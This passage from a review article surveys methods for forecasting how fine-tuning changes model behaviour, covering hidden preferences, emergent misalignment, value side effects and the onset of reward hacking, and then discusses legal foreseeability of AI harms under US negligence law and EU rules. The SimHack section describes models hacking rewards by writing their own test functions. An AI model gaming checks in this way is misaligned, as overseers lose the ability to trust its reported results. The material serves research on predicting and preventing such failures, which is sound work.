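|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
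| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Three of the four forecasts gave the correct direction of change. This is notable because GPT-4o found nothing in the data, even after the researchers told it that such data can pass on hidden preferences. The forecasts were much less useful for judging the size of the change. They missed by an average of 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for a forecast of no change.

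The New York forecast was wrong about the direction too. Fine-tuning on ordinary control data also reduced that preference, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came more from fine-tuning in general than from the hidden preference. Wang and colleagues call the result an anomaly and do not explain it.

The choice of the scaling coefficient $c$ raises a further problem. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 for each case. They say in one place that they took the best result, and in another that they took the largest value at which the model's answers stay coherent. If "best" meant closest to the outcome, they would have needed to know the outcome to choose $c$, and the method would not be a forecast. The published figures suggest "best" did not mean this, because in two safety tests where results for several coefficients are available, the researchers reported the highest rate even though a smaller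 coefficient came closer to the outcome.

But taking the highest rate means the method can never forecast a fall, because a coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged and gives the original rate. It therefore could not have foreseen the fall for New York. The forecast also depends on not raising the coefficient too far. With an average taken over 32 examples, the forecast for Reagan was 21.4% at $c=2$ but 3.2% at $c=3$, where the model's answers began to break down into repetitive nonsense.

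Wang and colleagues also treated small changes as no change, using thresholds that varied with the model and the task. The method's apparently perfect record on control data therefore depends partly on where they set those thresholds.

To assess safety, they forecast how often jailbreaks would succeed. The original rate was 40.75%. Across four datasets, the forecasts had a mean error of 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for forecasting no change. For one dataset, subtracting twice the average raised the rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding twice the average did, so the increase is hard to interpret as a sign of what the model would learn from the data.

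The method is at least faster than fine-tuning. On one chip, a forecast for Qwen3-14B took about seven and a half minutes, compared with 28 to 42 minutes for fine-tuning. For Google's Gemma, it took 11 or 12 minutes, compared with roughly one and a half to two hours. For datasets of this size, a developer who can safely fine-tune the model would probably do better to do that and see how it behaves.

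### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues ask which prompts will bring out emergent misalignment. They run the original model on the training prompts, take the hidden state at the last token in one of the middle layers, and average these to get a centre, $\mu$. For a test prompt with hidden state $x$, the distance from the data is

$$d = 1 - \frac{x\cdot\mu}{\|x\|\,\|\mu\|},$$

which is 0 if $x$ and $\mu$ point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

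The researchers calculated this distance for 822 prompts from real chatbot users, selected because a model could answer them harmfully. Another language model then rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and rating was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data got answers rated more evil. For the original models the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not already getting worse answers before fine-tuning.

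The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the ratings of single prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts. If they calculated the correlation from these averages, as their description suggests, a correlation of only about −0.23 across single prompts could have produced it. The figure also comes from the best layer in each case, which nobody could have picked in advance, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

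For three of the four harmful datasets, the nearby prompts also tended to be open-ended ones, such as requests for advice, which leave more room for a harmful answer. The distance may therefore partly measure how open-ended a prompt is. The insecure-code dataset did not show this link, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

A more basic gap in the method is that the centre depends only on the training prompts. Replacing every harmful answer in the dataset with a good one would leave all the distances unchanged, even though results from the control models in EMERGE suggest that it would prevent nearly all the misalignment. Developers can therefore use distance as a guide to where misbehaviour would appear if the data caused any, but they need another way to tell whether the data will cause it.

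Distance also did not predict the effect of rewording. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the original eight test questions for emergent misalignment or added random tokens to them, the ratings changed a lot, but their correlation with distance was between −0.23 and +0.07. A direction fitted to the ratings did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75, but it can't be fitted before training because it requires ratings of the fine-tuned model's answers.

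### Forecasting how one value affects another

Training a model to have a good quality sometimes gives it a bad one too. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that making models more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. To study such side effects, the team took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They fine-tuned four other models on one value at a time and measured the effect on the remaining values.

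Each test describes a situation in which two values recommend different actions, and another language model judges which one the tested model follows. If $a$ is how often the original model follows a value and $a'$ is how often the fine-tuned one does, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases}(a'-a)/(1-a) & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\ (a'-a)/a & \text{if } a' < a.\end{cases}$$

A rise from 60% to 70% gives 0.25, because it closes a quarter of the remaining gap. A fall from 60% to 45% gives −0.25.

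The researchers forecast how training on one value will affect another by measuring the similarity between the original model's representations of the two. One kind of representation, called a *persona vector*, is the average hidden state for answers that express a value minus the average for answers that oppose it. If the vectors for two values point in similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other.

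The best forecasts based on hidden states had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for forecasts made by comparing written descriptions of the values. Forecasting side effects from what the words mean may therefore be little better than guessing. Even a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. Similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't capture how training for honesty might affect kindness differently from the way training for kindness affects honesty. This limitation explains little of the shortfall, because a perfect symmetric forecast could have reached 0.89.

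In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then gave each model a conversation in which it seemed to have already acted against its values. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. When similarity was measured from written descriptions of the values instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance. This suggests that developers could use persona vectors before training to help choose which values to combine.

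These experiments used data that the researchers selected or wrote to express one value at a time. Real preference data mix many values with style, and a developer may not know what the data contain.

### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) start with such a mixed dataset, Dolci, which contains pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Developers can train on it with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answers without training a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues also used DPO for some of their models.

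Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find which features are active in each answer in the training data. They group related features and calculate how much more often each group appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. They use these differences to forecast what training will strengthen or weaken. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data, the forecasts explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed. Forecasts tied to particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, probably because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

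Using the method, the researchers also found that the preferred answers in Dolci often complied with unsafe requests. They expected training to weaken the model's safeguards, and its safety score did fall. The prompt-specific forecasts included odder changes, such as adding links when discussing sensitive topics and going along with users' speculative theories of physics.

The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the 90% may not hold for prompts unlike the training data, which developers usually worry about more. A model can also show a behaviour out of proportion to its share of the training data. In another experiment, the researchers added mentions of goblins to the answers for 5% of the prompts in each of two training stages. About half of the model's answers on one set of tests then mentioned goblins.

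After finding an unwanted feature, a developer can try to stop the model from learning it. The developer can subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the feature's strength, or use *inoculation prompting*, which means explicitly requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. This reduces the training pressure to learn the behaviour as a general habit, and the developer leaves the request out once the model is in use. For formatting habits such as bold text and emojis, penalising the feature and removing individual tokens from the training data worked most consistently.

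### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Cost of a forecast | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the data (Chen and colleagues) | A named failure and results from past fine-tuning | Reading each dataset with language models, after 154 fine-tuning runs to fit the formula | Flaws that no reader can see |
| Adding the average hidden state (Wang and colleagues) | Access to hidden states | About 7 to 12 minutes on one chip | The size of a change, and any fall |
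| Distance from the data (Li and colleagues) | Access to hidden states and evidence that the data are harmful | Running the original model on the training and test prompts | Whether the data cause harm at all |
| Value representations (Liu and colleagues) | Access to hidden states and sample answers for and against each value | Writing the answers and running the original model on them | Effects of data that mix many values |
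| Comparing features (Bhalla and colleagues) | Preference pairs and a feature dictionary | Running the dictionary on every answer | Rare habits tied to particular prompts |

A company that fine-tunes someone else's closed model can't see its hidden states, so the only one of these methods it can use is reading the data. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues could not test Wang and colleagues' method on much of their own benchmark. None of these studies compares all the methods on the same models and data.

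A developer could still combine the methods by first reading the data to judge whether a failure is likely, then using distance to choose prompts for testing the finished model. If another copy of the same model wrote the data, it is worth checking the hidden states even if the text looks fine. A forecast of no change would be weak reassurance in that case, because Wang and colleagues' method greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan.

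### Reinforcement learning

None of these five methods has been shown to work for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work. DPO is closer to reinforcement learning because it trains on preferences, but its pairs of answers exist before training starts, so a forecaster can read or average them, which isn't possible in reinforcement learning because it has no such answers in advance.

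*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) makes a narrower forecast about *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one of the paper's programming environments, the model can write its own test function and so pass its own tests. The paper forecasts the training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

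What a model already does occasionally can be a good guide to what it will learn. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) found that a model needed an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn medical codes it had got right at least once in 50 tries beforehand, and 11.4 to learn the others. But Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often at the start could take much longer to reach the halfway point than one that hacked less often.

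Their simulator keeps three probabilities for each training prompt: that the model will answer correctly, hack, or do something else. At each step, it draws imaginary answers from these probabilities and updates the probabilities for every prompt. In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto A(B_t)\odot S_t + C(B_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the table of probabilities, $B_t$ counts the answers just drawn, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $A$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $C$ lets a successful hack on one prompt encourage hacking on others. The researchers fit $A$ and $C$ to a few real training runs.

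The simulator used ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights to forecast the timing for eight training plans for a model with 4 billion. The median forecast was off by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5%. Simulation can be more accurate than real runs because the timing varies so much between runs that five are too few, and the simulator can produce 100 with little compute. The forecasts also ranked the plans well, with a correlation of 0.85, though that figure is uncertain with only eight plans.

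The simulator also helped the researchers choose better orders for the training prompts. In real training, the four orders they picked with it delayed the halfway point by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders. Putting easy prompts first tended to make hacking happen earlier, perhaps because correct answers to the hard prompts left for the end are too rare to compete with hacks.

Sampling more answers per prompt also made hacking start earlier. If a model hacks 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one hack that training can reward is 15% with 16 answers to a prompt and 47% with 64.

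All of this requires real runs in the same environment with the same set of prompts, and an automatic detector for the hack. The simulator can forecast when a known hack will take over, but not which new hack a model will discover. For example, one reward taught ChatGPT to mention goblins, and the simulator could have forecast the spread of these mentions only if someone had already thought to count them.

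## Judging what the law expects a developer to foresee

A forecaster has to decide how specifically to describe a failure before estimating its chance. The forecast "the model will give someone harmful advice" is far more likely to come true than a forecast of any particular piece of advice. Courts face the same choice when a model injures someone and its developer argues that nobody could have expected it.

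### Foreseeability in a negligence case

US negligence law lets people claim compensation from someone whose carelessness injured them. The injured person, or plaintiff, has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The causal link must also be close enough to justify liability, which lawyers call *proximate cause*. Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (*Journal of Tort Law*, 2026) that courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause.

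A judge decides whether there was a duty, and can end the case there. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped foreseeability from this stage. Courts in most states still consider it, and most of them look at the plaintiff's particular injury or risk. If the case continues, a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless, given how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. The jury then decides proximate cause by asking whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk.

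The best-known dispute about these stages is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railroad guard accidentally made a passenger's package fall. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railroad owed Palsgraf no duty because it could not have foreseen any danger to her. Judge William Andrews thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that foreseeability should be considered under proximate cause instead.

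### One death, described two ways

Abungu imagines a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. To make the case more concrete, suppose the agent learned from old records in which patients with a certain code on their files did well, because the code meant a cardiologist was already watching them. A software update then puts the code on this patient's file by mistake.

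Probably nobody could have foreseen the exact chain of events, because that would have meant knowing about the code, realising that the agent would treat it as a sign of low risk, and expecting the faulty update. But anyone could foresee that an agent that ranks patients may rank a sick one too low, and that a heart patient who waits too long may die.

The description also changes how large the risk seems. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if

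$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose there are 2,000 different ways for the agent to delay a patient fatally, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million per patient, and that a death counts as a loss of $5 million. Any one of them represents an expected loss of 50 cents per patient, so a $20 check by a nurse looks wasteful. Together they represent an expected loss of $1,000 per patient. If the check would catch most of them, it is careless to skip it. The broad description is the right one for this purpose, because a nurse can catch an error without having predicted how it would arise.

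Most state courts describe the foreseeable danger broadly when they consider breach. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent, because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

Courts often use a narrower description when they decide duty. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed, the family would lose before a jury heard the case.

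One intermediate description is that the agent mistook the effect of good care for low risk, the same error as in the asthma rule. Researchers have known about that kind of error since the 1990s, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable today, even if the faulty update was a surprise. Methods for forecasting behaviour from training data could also become evidence of what a developer could have known.

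### Whether opacity excuses the developer

Abungu discusses several legal scholars who think opaque systems could leave victims without a remedy. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if even its builders can't. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that if nobody can forecast all the ways a system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or safeguards would be enough. They add that a plaintiff who can't reconstruct the system's decision may be unable to prove fault or causation. Mark Chinen thinks a system that keeps learning by itself breaks the link between the harm and any human decision.

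These arguments show that specific errors can be impossible to anticipate, but a jury can find a breach even if nobody anticipated them. Two other scholars, Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, therefore hold that it is enough if the developer could foresee the general type of harm. The problem of proof is harder to answer. The family in the hospital case might easily show that the agent ranked the patient too low but have no way to show that better testing would have prevented the error.

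Abungu also argues that opacity results from developers' choices. They chose complex networks over readable models because the networks were more accurate, and in reinforcement learning they set a reward and let the model find its own strategy. Abungu calls these *abstraction choices* and argues that unpredictability developers created should not excuse them from liability. Abungu therefore proposes that judges treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable when they decide whether its developer owed a duty. Under this rule, the hospital case would reach a jury even if nobody could have predicted the scheduling error.

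The argument from choice is strongest where a readable model would have been good enough. Nobody can build a modern chatbot or general-purpose agent from short rules, so the developer's real choice was whether to build one. That choice may be a good reason to make developers pay for the harm their agents cause, but it is a better argument for liability without fault than for a finding of carelessness.

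A more serious weakness is that the reform changes only the duty rule. Under proximate cause, a jury could still reject the claim because the patient died through an unexpected chain of events. Abungu would leave that rule alone because juries already give both sides a fair chance. But if an obscure causal path shouldn't excuse the developer when a judge decides duty, it is hard to see why it should when a jury decides proximate cause.

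This weakness may matter less in practice, because courts have held that harm was foreseeable even when it followed a very strange chain of events. In one such case that Abungu cites, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander when workers removed the taxi.

### Who could have known

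In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane asks who could have foreseen the harm. People tend to assume that a system that talks like a person also understands the world like one, so they can't reliably anticipate its mistakes. Developers have the access and skill to investigate those mistakes but little incentive to look for them or publish what they find.

Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that it should not make decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published tests of the system's behaviour, independent tests on realistic uses, and data and code that outsiders can check.

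Rane applies this to the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car may never have learned that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Rane also imagines a case where the car only lacked examples of red-haired people doing so. A court could reasonably expect a developer to foresee jaywalking in general without expecting them to foresee a problem specific to red-haired jaywalkers.

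Some of Rane's factual claims are too strong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety results with many of their releases, though they choose what to include, whereas Rane says the makers of the main closed models publish no tests of how their models' behaviour could go wrong. Thinking Machines has also shown that variation between identical runs, which Rane describes as inescapable, can be removed.

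The main difficulty is the assumption that a diligent developer would find the danger, because even thousands of clean tests can't rule out a rare failure. Testing makes many harms foreseeable, but a court that presumed it would reveal every harm would in effect impose liability without fault.

Rane's incentives might not work as intended either. Rane expects a company that publishes a report of a danger to bear less responsibility for later accidents, because it has made them more foreseeable to others. But a pedestrian who never read the report is no safer, and the report also proves that the company knew about the danger. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the lawyer Lena Kempe advises companies to keep records of their test results, which she considers a crucial defence. Such records, like other documentation of how developers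 built a model, will mostly help developers who acted on what they found.

### *Garcia* and the suits that followed

US courts have decided little about what the law expects a developer to foresee. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of court records, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026.

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming closely attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024.

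In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue, including negligence. In Florida, a duty of care arises when someone's conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm to others. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's conclusion that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app. This is the broad description, in which the risk comes from the app's release rather than from any particular message.

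At this stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the companies were careless. Moen notes that the judge also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, and declined at that point to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

No jury considered the evidence. Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. Garcia's case formally ended on 15 October 2026, three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection. Goldman had suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope.

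The suits against OpenAI raise the question of what the company knew about particular users. One plaintiff blames ChatGPT for encouraging the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss that suit, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (summarized in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

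A complaint from April 2026, *Doe v. OpenAI*, alleges that OpenAI had much more specific knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces the allegations. OpenAI's automated system allegedly flagged a man's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down, and an employee restored it the next day. The man's ex-girlfriend later told OpenAI that he was stalking her, and says the company promised action but did nothing.

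If she can prove this, she won't need to rely on the general risks of chatbots. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which Rane discusses, California's Supreme Court held that therapists may have a duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient has threatened. Whether a chatbot company is in a similar position is an open question.

California law also stops AI companies from arguing that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The parents of a man who died of a drug overdose sued OpenAI in May 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that they rely on this law.

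In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg issued a procedural ruling that allowed a federal suit over a murder-suicide to continue alongside a related suit in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). Florida and at least six other states have sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, and Moen found no rulings in those cases by late October.

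In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a product liability case, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance software looked down for a dropped phone and hit two people, killing one. Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching the road. Rane says the jury found this unconvincing, but in August 2025 it put about two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla. The jury evidently thought the driver's carelessness didn't relieve Tesla of all responsibility.

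### Foreseeable misuse in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk systems, which include those for credit scoring and emergency patient triage, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also evaluate the risks that could arise from *reasonably foreseeable misuse* and take measures against them. The Act defines this misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

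The pneumonia model with the asthma rule, for example, suits an insurer but is dangerous in a hospital that uses it to decide whom to admit. A developer who sold it to insurers would have good reason to plan for hospitals using it this way.

The EU's AI Act mainly creates duties that regulators enforce, and it gives injured people no general right to compensation. They must instead rely on national negligence law or the EU's rules on defective products. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

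### Liability without carelessness

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The family in the hospital case would therefore not have to show that the developer could have foreseen the death under either description.

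Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the preamble says can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. An applicant who lost only money because a credit model refused a loan would have to use other laws.

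The directive also addresses the problem of proof that Benhamou and Ferland describe. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. A court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, though the company can rebut this presumption. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, so a claimant could benefit from showing that the company broke the AI Act's rules on foreseeable misuse.

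### Systems that keep learning

A system that keeps learning may become dangerous only after people start to use it. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has this control if it can still supply updates, as developers of online models nearly always can.

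Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This reasoning resembles Abungu's, but its effect is broader because it isn't limited to whether the developer owed a duty.

The developer may still have the *development risk defence*, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability if it proves that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance. It also covers knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product, so developers who update their models have to keep up with research. EU countries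 may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and may restrict it for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it.

It also matters here how broadly the problem is described. In the hospital case, the developer could argue that nobody could have discovered the agent's reliance on that particular code. The family could reply that researchers have known for decades that models learn such patterns from the records of treated patients. No court has yet decided how specific the knowledge must be under the new directive, but the developer would have to prove that the knowledge was unavailable.

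New research could quickly weaken this defence. In 2025, researchers reported subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a preference to another model through lists of numbers. Before then, a developer might have persuaded a court that nobody could have discovered such a defect. That will be much harder for a developer who trains a model on another model's outputs and releases it in 2027.
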